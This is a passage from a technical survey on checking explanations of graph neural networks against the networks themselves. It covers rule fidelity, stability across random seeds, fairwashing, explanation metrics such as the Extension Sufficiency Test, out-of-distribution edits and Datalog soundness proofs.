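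A more serious worry is that message passing makes neighbours alike whatever the network has learned. Suppose a graph consists of separate groups of accounts, and each account has dealt with all the others in its group. The reported-accounts network gives every member of a group the same score, which is the number of reports in the group minus 2.5. The rule "suspicious if most of its neighbours are predicted suspicious" then has 100% fidelity. It would still have 100% fidelity if the network's threshold were 10.5, or if the network added up the accounts' ages instead of their reports, so the rule can't show what the network has learned.

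Real graphs are less extreme, but neighbours still share much of their input. Further rounds of message passing tend to make their embeddings more similar, an effect called oversmoothing. Geng and colleagues mention this as the reason structural differences between nodes are often hard to recover from the embeddings.

The published rule for active users in the Questions dataset has the same weakness. It describes them as users whose neighbours, one and two steps away, are mostly active too. The rule would agree perfectly with a network that called every user active, because every user would satisfy it, and with a network that called every user inactive, because no user would.

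Rules that use neighbours' predicted classes can still be informative. Armgaan and colleagues include these classes deliberately, as a sign of how strongly the network has learned to treat connected nodes as alike. Such a rule is more informative when it describes neighbours whose predictions differ from the node's own, because message passing wouldn't produce that pattern by itself. In BA-Shapes, GnnXemplar describes the tip of a planted house as a node connected only to two "middle" nodes. A middle node has one tip, one base node and the other middle node as neighbours. A reader can work out the shape of a house from these rules, although applying them to a new graph requires the network's predictions, because the rule for each class refers to other classes.

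It is also possible that a neighbour's class can be predicted from its embedding one round before the end. The neighbour's predicted class would then be a reasonable summary of what the node receives in the last round. Testing this requires the network's intermediate embeddings. An easier check is to train a second network of the same design on randomly shuffled labels and write rules for it in the same way. If "its neighbours are predicted the same" has similar fidelity for the second network, the pattern comes from the design and tells us little about what the first network learned.

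### Different explanations from different runs

If many rules fit equally well, a randomized method may return a different one on each run. Geng and colleagues measured this by running each method with three random seeds. Their stability score is the number of subgraphs that appear in all three runs, divided by the number of subgraphs in the run that produced the most.

| Method | Stability, Mutagenicity | Stability, BBBP |
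|---|---|---|
| GLGExplainer | 40.0% | no rules |
| GraphTrail | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| LogicXGNN | 66.7% | 60.0% |

These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers also retrained the GNN for each seed. LogicXGNN is deterministic, so it always returns the same explanation for the same network and data. A third of its Mutagenicity subgraphs failed to recur, which must therefore reflect differences between the runs' networks or training data, and the changes in the explanations may have been correct. For the other two methods, the scores combine the effects of changes in the network and randomness in the explainer.

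GraphTrail has some instability of its own. Its developers told Geng and colleagues that its final subgraphs can vary from seed to seed while its fidelity stays about the same. On BBBP, its fidelity before grounding averaged 97.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, although one subgraph in five recurred. Different explanations seem to fit equally well here, but the faulty drawing code produced the subgraphs, so the underlying computation trees may have been more stable than the pictures.

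The scores also depend on rule length. LogicXGNN's stability was nearly perfect with about three concepts per class, and Geng and colleagues moved to five or six per class to make the comparison more discriminating. With so few subgraphs, one more or one fewer shifts a score by roughly eight points or more.

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) encountered the same ambiguity outside rule extraction, in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*. They trained GNNs to distinguish two kinds of artificial graph. In Erdős–Rényi graphs, edges connect nodes at random. Barabási–Albert graphs grow one node at a time, and each new node is more likely to attach to well-connected ones. Each node had four features: its degree, the average degree of its neighbours, its clustering coefficient (the share of pairs of its neighbours that are connected) and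 its core number. The core number is the largest $k$ for which the node belongs to a subgraph where every node has at least $k$ neighbours.

Every network reached 100% accuracy, but the feature importances from GNNExplainer changed with the seed, sometimes drastically. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov point out that the networks, the explainer or both could be responsible. Degree was often no more important than core number or neighbours' degree, which they also treat as a warning sign because the two kinds of graph differ mainly in their degree distributions.

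The explanations may change with the seed and still be accurate. Each new node in these Barabási–Albert graphs arrives with three edges, so practically every node has a core number of 3. In random graphs with as many edges, many nodes have a core number of 4 and some fall below 3. A network could therefore separate the two kinds of graph by core number alone or by degree alone, and which one it uses could depend on the seed.

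To separate the two sources of variation, researchers can freeze one network and rerun the explainer with several seeds, then retrain the network and apply a deterministic explainer. When two runs on a frozen network produce different-looking rules, it helps to compare the rules' predictions. For a yes-or-no class, rules with fidelities $F_1$ and $F_2$ must agree on at least $F_1 + F_2 - 1$ of the graphs, so two rules with 95% fidelity agree on at least 90%. On graphs where they disagree, exactly one rule matches the network, and running the network shows which. These graphs are therefore good candidates to check when searching for counterexamples.

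A stable explanation can still be wrong. A method whose vocabulary contains only the number of neighbours might return Rule B in every run.

### Fairwashing

So far the mismatch between rule and network has been accidental. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* that it can also be deliberate. They define fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values. In their scenario, a company that fears an audit of its unfair model shows the auditor a fairer-looking rule list instead.

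Their algorithm, LaundryML, first labels a group of people with the model's predictions. It then searches for rule lists that minimise

$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{error} + \beta\cdot\text{unfairness} + \lambda K.$$

The error is the rate of disagreement with the model, $K$ is the number of rules, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set the weights on unfairness and length. Unfairness is the difference between two groups, such as men and women, in how often they get the favourable prediction. The algorithm lists many good candidates, and the company can pick the most convenient one. Aïvodji and colleagues found rule lists that matched the models closely and were considerably less unfair.

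Two years later, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) measured how much this reduces fidelity. Its main figures are for logistic regressions (weighted sums of features), not rule lists. These explanations were less than half as unfair as the original model, yet their fidelity stayed above 92% on census incomes, 96% on a bank's marketing data, 81% on criminal reoffending and 90% on credit-card defaults. Fidelity was similar on people not used to construct the explanations, so a held-out set would not have exposed the manipulation.

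Fidelity falls so little because only some predictions in the smaller group need to change. Changing a share $\delta$ of that group's predictions is enough to shrink the gap between the two groups by $\delta$. If the smaller group makes up a share $s$ of the population, fidelity falls by only $s\delta$. On the census data, the models' gap between men and women was 16 or 17 percentage points. If women were a third of the sample, halving a gap of 17 points would mean changing 8.5% of their predictions, or less than 3% of all predictions.

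These experiments concern a gap in outcomes rather than the omission of a sensitive feature, but omitting one can reduce fidelity just as little. Suppose a model uses a sensitive feature, and another feature matches it for 97% of people. A rule that substitutes the second feature for the first has a fidelity of at least 97% and doesn't mention the sensitive one. Aïvodji and colleagues cite later work on explanations that match a model closely using different, innocuous-looking features.

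Neither study involved GNNs, and there is no sign that the developers of GNN explainers have manipulated their rules. An auditor with access to the model can also easily defend against the original attack by computing the gap from the model's own predictions. Hidden use of a feature is harder to detect, because the auditor has to change that feature and run the model again. A rule can also hide a feature's use without any dishonesty, since an ordinary search for a short rule with high fidelity may select the innocuous feature by chance.

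### What people prefer

Armgaan and colleagues asked 60 people with a background in computer science or engineering to compare text explanations with explanations drawn as subgraphs. Each person answered five questions, and participants chose text in 200 of the 300 answers. Forty-five people chose text more often, and the other 15 chose subgraphs more often. The preference for text was significant for every question except one, for which the researchers had deliberately picked a small and simple subgraph.

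Because the study compared explanation formats, the researchers left node features out of the text so that both versions contained only structural information. This made the comparison fairer, but participants therefore judged different explanations from the feature-based ones that GnnXemplar normally produces.

The researchers told participants there were "no right or wrong answers". One criterion was how clearly an explanation communicated the model's reasoning, but participants had no way to check that reasoning. If the researchers had shown them Rule B in plain English and Rule A as a crowded diagram, many might well have preferred Rule B.

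Geng and colleagues decided against a user study, partly because an explanation that seems clear to a layperson may be wrong about the chemistry. That may be too dismissive, since people can't use an explanation they don't understand. A more useful study would show participants an explanation and ask them to predict the network's output on new graphs, including some where the likely cues conflict. Their scores would measure how well they had learned the network's behaviour from the explanation, but wouldn't show how the network produces that behaviour.

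### What a behavioural rule is good for

A rule that matches the network's predictions is enough for many purposes. A bank could use Rule B to estimate how many accounts the network will flag next month, provided that next month's accounts resemble this month's. Such rules can also expose a network's mistakes.

The best example is the Questions dataset, where GnnXemplar's rule for inactive users matched the network's labels even when those labels were wrong. In one of Armgaan and colleagues' drawings, three active users are surrounded by inactive ones, and the network labelled all three inactive. The network's precision for the inactive class was only 0.68, so about a third of the users it labelled inactive were active.

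GLGExplainer's formula for BAMultiShapes likewise exposed the mistake that Azzolin and colleagues' network made on graphs with all three shapes. Neither case required knowing how the network computed its answers.

Armgaan and colleagues think class imbalance probably caused the mistake on Questions. Most users are active, so the assumption that connected users are alike is usually correct, and the network may have applied it to inactive users too. But the network is a GCN, and its three rounds of message passing mix each user's features with those of the neighbours. That could make connected users look alike even if the classes were equal in size. Either cause would produce the same rule, so we can't tell from the rule which one was responsible.

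However, the two explanations suggest different repairs. Giving inactive users more weight in training should help if the cause is imbalance, while a design that keeps a user's own features separate from the neighbours' would be better if the cause is mixing. A reasonable first experiment would be to retrain the same design with the classes reweighted. If the network still mislabelled inactive users' neighbours, imbalance would seem less likely.

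GnnXemplar can't settle such questions because it uses only the network's embeddings. Armgaan and colleagues plan to use mechanistic interpretability to study how features and graph structure interact inside the network. This approach examines how a network's weights and internal activations produce its output.

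## Changing the graph to see whether the explanation still holds

The number of neighbours and the number of reports rarely vary independently in the held-out accounts, so Rule B scores very well on them. To vary one without the other, we copy the graph, change one thing in the copy, and run both the rule and the network on it. This requires no new data, but we must be able to run the network on inputs we choose.

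### Two kinds of edit

The first kind of edit doesn't change the rule's answer. If the rule covers everything the network relies on, the network's answer shouldn't change either. For each of the 94 held-out accounts that both Rule B and the network mark as suspicious, we separately clear the reports on all its neighbours but keep the edges. Rule B still returns true because it only counts neighbours. The network's score falls to −1.5 if the account itself has a report and to −2.5 if it doesn't, so its answer changes on all 94.

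The second kind of edit changes the rule's answer, and the network's answer should then change too. There are 96 accounts that neither Rule B nor the network marks, all with fewer than three neighbours. Connecting each of them to three more unreported accounts makes Rule B true for all 96 but doesn't change the network's score.

| Edit | Accounts | Rule B changes | Network changes | Rule A changes |
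|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the neighbours' reports | 94 | 0 | 94 | 94 |
| Add three unreported neighbours | 96 | 96 | 0 | 0 |

Rule B's fidelity is zero on these 190 edited accounts. Each account is a counterexample of the kind a refinement loop is designed to find, but it is more informative than most because only one thing changed, so we know what the network did or didn't respond to.

The result depends on the choice of edit. If we had given each of the 94 accounts one more unreported neighbour, neither the rule's output nor the network's would have changed, and Rule B would have passed the first test perfectly. A useful edit changes something that the network might use but the rule leaves out, or something that the rule uses but the network might not. Naming the rival explanation first (here, that the network counts reports) makes it easier to pick an edit for which the two explanations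 predict different outputs.

Edits can also come from counterfactual explainers, which search for a change to the graph that flips the network's prediction. Running the rule on the changed graph shows whether the rule's prediction flips too. Small changes are the most useful, because it is hard to tell which part of a molecule mattered if half of it had to be rewritten, but they aren't always available. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) found that one method, GCFExplainer, flipped the prediction on every real graph but made much larger edits.

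### Sufficiency and necessity of highlighted subgraphs

Researchers have mostly developed editing tests for highlighted subgraphs. Let $R$ be the highlighted part of a graph $G$, let $C$ be the rest, and let $p(\hat y \mid G)$ be the probability that the network gives to the class it predicts for $G$. The two most common metrics are

$$\text{Fid-} = \big|\,p(\hat y \mid G) - p(\hat y \mid R)\,\big|, \qquad \text{Fid+} = \big|\,p(\hat y \mid G) - p(\hat y \mid C)\,\big|.$$

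Fid- keeps only the highlight, and a low value means that the highlight is sufficient for the prediction. Fid+ deletes the highlight, and a high value means that the highlight is necessary. RFid- and RFid+ delete only some edges, chosen at random. RFid- deletes edges outside the highlight, and RFid+ deletes edges inside it.

In their 2025 study of faithfulness, Azzolin and colleagues showed that these metrics and several others are special cases of two quantities:

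$$\text{Suf}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_R}\big[d(G, G')\big], \qquad \text{Nec}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_C}\big[d(G, G')\big].$$

Here $d$ measures how much the network's output changes between the original graph and the edited graph $G'$. Edits drawn from $p_R$ leave the highlight intact, and edits drawn from $p_C$ leave everything else intact. The faithfulness score is the harmonic mean of the two quantities after each is converted to a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

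The tester has to choose $d$, $p_R$ and $p_C$, and the choice can decide the result. Rule B's first test went from complete failure to complete success when the distribution of edits changed. Azzolin and colleagues proved that, for some networks and graphs, such a change can move a score across its whole range. They also ranked three networks by the sufficiency of their explanations under two distributions of edits, and the top two swapped places. Those two were only two or three points apart on a 100-point scale, which is about as large as the variation between training runs, so the change in ranking is weaker evidence than the proof. A faithfulness score means little unless its publisher also describes the edits.

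Some necessity metrics also give the same score when irrelevant edges are added to the highlight. Account P loses its "suspicious" label if it loses either of its two reported neighbours. Suppose that the highlight consists of the edges to those two neighbours and that RFid+ deletes each highlighted edge with a probability of 10%. The prediction changes if at least one edge is deleted, which happens 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time. Adding the edges to P's two unreported neighbours leaves the result at 19%, although half of the highlight is now irrelevant.

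Azzolin and colleagues fix this by deleting a fixed number of edges from the highlight. Deleting one edge at random changes the prediction every time with the two-edge highlight but only half the time with the four-edge one. They confirmed the difference on GSAT, a network that produces its own highlights. When they enlarged the highlight from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, the RFid+ score rose only from 18 to 21, while their own necessity score fell from 54 to 34.

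### Highlights that encode the answer

GSAT is a self-explainable GNN, a type of model that consists of two networks in sequence. An extractor $e$ takes the whole graph and selects a subgraph, which serves as the explanation. A classifier $g$ then makes the prediction from that subgraph alone, so $f(G) = g(e(G))$. It therefore seems that the explanation must contain whatever determined the prediction.

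In 2026, Azzolin and colleagues showed that this doesn't follow, because the extractor can work out the answer itself and pass it on in code. Their example is a dataset they call RBGV. Each graph contains red and blue nodes connected at random, plus one green and one violet node with no edges. A graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones. Consider this network:

$$e(G) = \begin{cases} \text{green node} & \text{if red} \ge \text{blue} \\ \text{violet node} & \text{if blue} > \text{red} \end{cases} \qquad g(R) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } R \text{ is green} \\ 1 & \text{if } R \text{ is violet} \\ 0.5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

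The network classifies every graph correctly. Every graph contains one green node and one violet node, so these colours can't distinguish the classes, yet the explanations suggest that green nodes make a graph negative and violet nodes make it positive. The extractor counts red and blue nodes, which never appear in an explanation. Swapping green and violet in both formulas gives an equally accurate network with the opposite explanations.

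Azzolin and colleagues' theorem generalises the example. It applies when every graph contains a set of nodes, one for each class, like the green and violet nodes here, the true label depends only on the graph, and the extractor marks each node as clearly in or clearly out of the explanation. Under these conditions, each of five published designs, including GSAT, has a network that uses those nodes as a code for the label and achieves the lowest possible loss.

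The theorem shows only that such a solution exists, but a second theorem gives a reason to expect training to find it sometimes. Most of these designs reward small highlights during training, and an uninformative subgraph no larger than the real explanation can achieve an equal or lower loss.

The usual metrics can miss the problem entirely. For example, given a graph with three red nodes and two blue ones, the network predicts 0 and highlights the green node.

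- Fid- keeps only the green node. There are now zero red and zero blue nodes, a tie, so the network still highlights green and predicts 0. The highlight counts as sufficient.
- Fid+ removes the green node. The classifier no longer receives a node it recognises and outputs 0.5, so the highlight counts as necessary.
- RFid- deletes edges outside the highlight. This doesn't alter the number of red or blue nodes, so the prediction stays the same.

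Necessity metrics are especially unsuitable here because the classifier gets the answer from the green node, so removing that node will always affect the output.

### The Extension Sufficiency Test

Each of these metrics allows only one kind of edit. Azzolin and colleagues' alternative, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), considers every graph that lies between the highlight and the full input:

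$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(g(e(G)),\, g(e(G'))\big).$$

The test keeps the highlighted part of the graph and may remove any combination of other nodes and edges. It uses the largest change in output rather than the average, because an average could hide one removal with a large effect among many with little effect. In the example above, keeping only the green node, the violet node and the two blue nodes leaves more blue than red, so the prediction changes to 1 and the test rejects the explanation.

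There are usually too many intermediate graphs to try them all, so the test samples them at random. It keeps each outside node with probability one half, then does the same for each remaining edge.

To compare metrics, the researchers built a benchmark from accurate networks whose explanations they knew to be unfaithful. The explanations consisted of uninformative parts, such as background patches in images of digits or punctuation marks in sentences. A provider could plant such explanations to hide a network's use of a protected attribute. Each metric used up to 50 edits per graph and rejected an explanation if any edit gave the wrong result. The table shows the percentage of explanations that each metric rejected, as a range over three network designs. A perfect metric would reject all of them. Suf here replaces everything outside the highlight with the corresponding part of another graph.

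| Dataset | Fid- | Fid+ | RFid- | Suf | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV (coloured nodes) | 12–32 | 15–27 | 0–11 | 0–3 | 48–49 |
| MNISTsp (handwritten digits) | 65–93 | 38–58 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| MUTAG (molecules) | 21–70 | 4–5 | 70–75 | 99 | 94–97 |
| SST2P (sentences by sentiment) | 8–51 | 9–44 | 4–14 | 7–14 | 49–62 |

EST is the only metric in the table that never comes close to zero. Suf does slightly better on molecules but fails on RBGV because the replacement comes from a graph with the same label. If blue nodes were in the majority before the swap, they still are afterwards.

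A metric that rejected every explanation could also score well here. The researchers therefore trained networks whose explanations contained all the relevant information, such as every blue node in a positive RBGV graph. EST rejected between 1% and 7% of these explanations, while Suf rejected between 35% and 93%. Because Suf also rejects many good explanations, its 99% on digits and molecules is much less impressive.

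EST's rejection rate of about 50% on RBGV is probably related to its random sampling. With three red and two blue nodes, about 19% of samples leave blue in the majority, so 50 samples will almost certainly include one. With 60 red and 20 blue nodes, the chance is less than one in 700,000 per sample. Allowing more samples raised the rejection rate for one network to about 65%. Deleting all the red nodes from a negative graph, or all the blue nodes from a positive one, would work better because it reverses the answer on any graph that contains both colours. But someone would have to suspect that the colours matter before trying this, which isn't necessary with random sampling.

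### Explanations from normally trained networks

Azzolin and colleagues then trained networks in the normal way, without planting anything. The last three columns show the percentage of explanations that each metric rejected:

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | EST | Fid- | RFid- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.0 | 6.2 |
| RBGV | DIR | 98.0 | 70.2 | 27.7 | 30.3 |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | 54.1 | 77.6 |
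| MNISTsp | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | 68.9 | 95.5 |
| MUTAG | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | 50.7 | 36.8 |
| MUTAG | SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | 61.9 | 50.3 |
| SST2P | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SST2P | DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | 37.8 | 14.4 |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 4.4 |

Some of these networks learned their own codes for the labels. In one run, DIR explained negative sentences by highlighting the comma and the full stop. SMGNN highlighted background patches for digits, and in one run on RBGV it highlighted the green and violet nodes for negative graphs. Other explanations were reasonable, with GSAT highlighting the digits and SMGNN, on the sentences, highlighting emotional words.

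The researchers had tuned the networks to produce small highlights, and DIR's highlights could cover only 1% of the nodes on RBGV and 10% on SST2P. Networks with looser settings may produce fewer explanations of this kind.

GSAT's run on RBGV is the most instructive because its explanations look right. It highlighted roughly one red node in each negative graph and one blue node in each positive graph. Fid- rejected only 0.9% of these explanations, since a single blue node is itself a graph with more blue than red. EST rejected 58.7%. The network has to compare all the red nodes with all the blue ones, which a single highlighted node doesn't show.

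A rejection doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful. Some of the intermediate graphs are unlike anything in the training data, and the network's answer may change for that reason alone. Azzolin and colleagues accept this and would rather reject some faithful explanations than let unfaithful ones through.

The test also misses redundancy. If a highlight contains everything relevant along with much that is irrelevant, no edit outside it will change the prediction. GSAT, for example, had a rejection rate of zero on sentences because it highlighted every word. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) makes the same criticism of Fid-, which can favour highlights with many redundant edges. A sufficiency score is therefore hard to interpret unless the size of the highlight is also known.

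### Edited graphs may be unlike the training data

The most serious objection to editing tests is that they may create out-of-distribution graphs. Deleting half the atoms in a molecule leaves a graph that no longer represents a molecule, and a network trained on real molecules may respond to it arbitrarily.

The edits to Rule B's accounts have this problem too, because accounts with many neighbours and no reports nearby are rare in that graph. We can't avoid this by editing more carefully, because any graph that separates two features that nearly always occur together is unusual. This doesn't matter for the one-line network, which applies the same sum to every account. But a trained network could behave differently on unusual graphs, so a rule that fails the test on them may still describe how the network handles ordinary ones.

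Di Mauro and colleagues point out that "removing an edge" can mean two things. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph, and the network then recomputes everything that depends on the edges, such as each node's number of neighbours. Message suppression keeps the edge but sets the message it carries to zero.

Deleting edges and suppressing messages give the same result in a network that adds up messages, such as a GIN, but can give different results in one that averages them. Suppose two of account P's four neighbours are reported, so the average is 0.5. If we delete the edges to the unreported neighbours, the average rises to 1. If we suppress their messages instead, it stays at 0.5, because those messages were already zero and the network still divides by four. The unreported neighbours therefore matter only when we delete the edges. Both results are correct, because deletion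 tests what would happen if P had never dealt with those accounts, while suppression tests what their messages contribute.

Di Mauro and colleagues measured the effect on nine graph-classification datasets. They ranked edges by importance using each kind of removal, then scored both rankings under each kind. For GINs the choice made no difference, as the theory predicts. In nine of the 11 combinations of dataset and design involving GCNs or attention networks, each ranking scored better under the kind of removal that had produced it. One explainer can therefore look better than another simply because the test removes edges the same way it does. Neither kind of removal solves the original problem, since deletion can produce impossible molecules and suppression can produce internal computations that never occurred in training.

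In *NICE*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to shrinking messages towards zero. Even when they kept the annotated correct explanation and masked everything else, the network's embeddings shifted away from those of the original graph. If masking multiplies some messages by $\rho$, and those messages carry a share $\eta$ of the total squared size, that layer's total falls to at most $1 - (1-\rho^2)\eta$ of what it was. For example, halving messages that carry half the total leaves at most 62.5% of it, and the effect accumulates over the layers. A prediction might therefore change because the signals are weaker overall, regardless of which edges they came from.

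Their alternative replaces a message $m$ with

$$\sqrt{\rho}\, m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ has the same length as $m$ but a random direction. This destroys information while keeping the expected squared length the same. An explainer built on it recovered annotated explanations better than earlier ones on eight benchmarks, with average recall 8.67% above the best alternative. That mostly measures plausibility, although Luo and colleagues also report better fidelity.

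Although the noise is gentler in size, it can still produce messages that make no sense. In the reported-accounts network each message is a single number, so the noise turns a reported neighbour's 1 into either 1 or −1, but an account cannot have −1 reports. An unreported neighbour's message has length zero, so the noise leaves it at zero, and this method cannot show what would happen if someone reported that neighbour.

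*Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) describes a counterfactual explainer that can add edges and change node features as well as delete edges, which makes it easier to stay close to realistic graphs. According to the paper, this reduces the out-of-distribution problem but doesn't fully solve it.

Other researchers retrain the network so that edited graphs are no longer unfamiliar. Di Mauro and colleagues cite GInX-Eval as an example. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, 2026) trains new networks to concentrate on the nodes an explanation highlights, then measures how well they perform on data from a different distribution. It aims to test whether the explanation identifies what causes the label in the data, which is useful to know in drug discovery. But retraining produces a different network, so good results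 wouldn't show that the original one used those nodes.

A matched control seems more practical for testing a rule. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) compared each network's highlights with random subgraphs of the same size. One network scored a perfect 0.00 on a measure of unfaithfulness for molecules, but random subgraphs also scored 0.00, so the result was no evidence that the highlights were faithful.

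One can compare an edit to the part of the graph named in the explanation with an edit of similar size elsewhere. Suppose deleting P's edges to its two reported neighbours changes the prediction, but deleting the edges to its two unreported neighbours doesn't. Both edits halve P's neighbourhood, so the loss of two neighbours can't by itself explain the change. To test a rule about nitro groups, one could replace the nitro group in some molecules and a different group of similar size in others.

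It also helps to replace parts of the graph with values that occur in real data instead of deleting them. Azzolin and colleagues (2026) coloured two corner patches of each digit image according to its class, then trained two networks whose explanations highlighted the digit but not the patches. Accuracy was close to 100%. When they gave the patches the colours of a different class, accuracy fell to 0.1% for one network and 3.4% for the other. When they blacked out the digit instead, it fell to about 9%, roughly chance. The networks needed both the digit and the patches, although their explanations showed only the digit. The recoloured images paired one class's digit with another class's colours, which was new to the networks, but they had seen each part many times.

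### Applying these results to rules

The warning about the choice of edits applies equally to rules, as Rule B's two opposite results show. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) has another result that applies to rules that come from local explanations. It compares two classifiers. The first outputs yes if a graph has at least one edge, and the second outputs yes if every node has an edge. For both classifiers, the smallest subgraph that keeps the answer is any single edge when both output yes, and any single node when both output no.

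A method that builds its rule only from the smallest local explanations on such graphs therefore can't tell the two classifiers apart, however many graphs it uses. We can tell them apart by editing a graph. If we remove both edges to one node of a triangle, the first classifier still outputs yes, but the second outputs no.

Label-encoding explanations can undermine rules of this type too. A method like GLGExplainer, run on highlights from the RBGV network, could return "negative if the explanation contains a green node, positive if it contains a violet one" with 100% fidelity. Every real graph contains both a green and a violet node, so if the rules were grounded in the input graphs, both would always be true and data-grounded fidelity would be zero. The answer can't leak in this way into a rule that refers only to the input graph. If a rule uses the network's predictions or explanations,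 the tester has to recompute them after each edit and check whether the rule just repeats the answer.

The Extension Sufficiency Test itself needs some changes. It keeps a subgraph fixed and deletes other things, whereas a test for a rule should keep the rule's answer fixed. Write $r$ for the rule, $f$ for the network's prediction and $\mathcal{E}(G)$ for a set of allowed edits of $G$. A natural equivalent is

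$$\max_{G' \in \mathcal{E}(G),\; r(G') = r(G)} \mathbb{1}\big[f(G') \ne f(G)\big],$$

which is 1 if some edit changes the network's answer but not the rule's. For Rule B it is 1 on all 94 accounts in the first test, provided that the allowed edits include clearing reports. Many rules aren't meant to be exact, and for those the share of edits that cause a disagreement is fairer than the maximum.

The allowed edits should include additions. Suppose a network has correctly learned the BAMultiShapes condition, that a graph contains exactly two of the three shapes (house, grid and wheel). If a graph contains a house and a grid, no deletion outside them changes the network's answer, so highlighting them passes the original test. The rule "contains a house and a grid" would rightly fail once the test allowed adding a wheel, because the wheel changes the network's answer but not the rule's. Edge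 deletions must also remove the edge itself, because a rule that counts neighbours can't be run on a graph in which an edge exists but carries no message.

If a graph has several edges, any single edge gets a necessity score of zero as an explanation for "the graph has an edge", because the statement stays true when that edge is deleted. A rule avoids this problem if the edit makes the whole rule false, here by deleting every edge. If the rule joins alternatives with "or", the edit has to make all of them false.

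When a rule joins conditions with "and", it is better to break them one at a time. For example, a rule might require at least three reports, on the account or its neighbours, and at least three neighbours. Isolating a suspicious account completely breaks both conditions and changes the network's answer, so the rule seems correct. Removing only P's unreported neighbours breaks just the second condition, and the network still predicts "suspicious", which shows that this condition doesn't belong in the rule.

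Azzolin and colleagues (2025) prove that, for networks that give different neighbourhoods different embeddings, the only perfectly faithful highlight is the whole input, which means all nodes up to $L$ steps away, or the whole graph in graph classification. Such a highlight is the same whatever the network has learned. The theorem matters less for rules, because it treats any change in the output probabilities, however small, as relevant, while a rule predicts only the class. Rule A, for example, fits on one line and gives the same class as the network after every possible edit. For a trained network, only a proof could establish such agreement, since a tester can try only some of the edits.

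## Checking rules against the network's weights and activations

A proof covers every graph, including those produced by edits that no tester would have tried. For Rule A, the proof is that a whole number of reports exceeds 2.5 exactly when it is at least 3. The rule is therefore sound, meaning that on any graph where it holds, the network makes the stated prediction. It is also complete, meaning that it holds whenever the network makes that prediction.

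A sound rule has 100% precision on every possible graph, and a complete rule has 100% recall. A rule can have one property without the other. For example, the rule "at least ten reports" is sound for this network but incomplete, because it misses every suspicious account with three to nine reports.

Another proof of soundness extends more easily to larger networks. Every input to the score has a positive weight, so adding an account, an edge or a report can never lower it. The smallest graphs that satisfy Rule A consist of either a reported account with two reported neighbours or an unreported account with three. Both accounts score 0.5. Any other account that satisfies the rule has one of these patterns in its neighbourhood, so it scores at least 0.5. Running the network on these two graphs is therefore enough to prove the rule sound for infinitely many graphs.

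### Networks without negative weights

Much of the work on soundness concerns knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". A GNN reads the known facts and predicts missing ones. Researchers usually write the rules in Datalog, a logic language in which a rule derives a new fact from a list of others. In Datalog, one half of Rule A is

$$\text{reported}(x) \wedge \text{edge}(x,y) \wedge \text{edge}(x,z) \wedge \text{reported}(y) \wedge \text{reported}(z) \wedge y \ne z \rightarrow \text{suspicious}(x).$$

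In *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (2023), Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues proved that every GNN that has no negative weights and aggregates by sum or maximum is equivalent to a Datalog program, and that an algorithm can compute the program from the weights. This is surprising because a sum can include any number of neighbours, while a Datalog rule mentions a fixed number. In the reported-accounts network, however, reports beyond the third make no difference.

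Checking a given rule is simpler than computing the whole program. The tester builds a dataset that contains only the facts in the rule's conditions and runs the network on it. If different variables could stand for the same thing, the tester repeats the test for each such case. The rule is sound if the network predicts the rule's conclusion every time. Any dataset on which it doesn't is a counterexample.

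### Accurate networks with no sound rules

Ordinary training produces negative weights, which can make every Datalog rule unsound. Suppose the reported-accounts network also subtracted 0.1 for each neighbour with a verified identity. An account with three reports would then score below zero if it also had six verified neighbours. A rule requiring 100 reports would also be unsound, because 1,000 verified neighbours would outweigh them. A Datalog rule of this kind can't require that something be absent, so it can't exclude such cases.

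Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, found this problem in R-GCN, a popular GNN for knowledge graphs. They call an output unbounded if adding enough facts can always push its score below the threshold, and they can often detect this from the weights. They trained R-GCN on existing knowledge graphs plus the consequences of simple rules, such as "if R(x,y), then S(x,y)". On one dataset the network reached 99.66% accuracy, yet all of its outputs were unbounded, so it had no sound Datalog rules. The same was true of R-GCN in every other experiment.

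When the researchers set negative weights to zero during training, accuracy on that dataset was 99.67%, and 98% of the rules used to build it were sound for the network. The restriction hurt performance on data that also followed rules containing "not". The table shows percentages for one such dataset. In the middle three rows, the researchers set the smallest weights to zero until more than a chosen share of the outputs could never fall when facts were added.

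| Training | Accuracy | Unbounded outputs | Rules without "not" that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.0 | 100 | 0 |
| More than 0% of outputs never fall | 79.5 | 90.9 | 0 |
| More than 25% | 71.1 | 72.7 | 8 |
| More than 50% | 69.6 | 45.5 | 30 |
| No negative weights | 66.9 | 0 | 52 |

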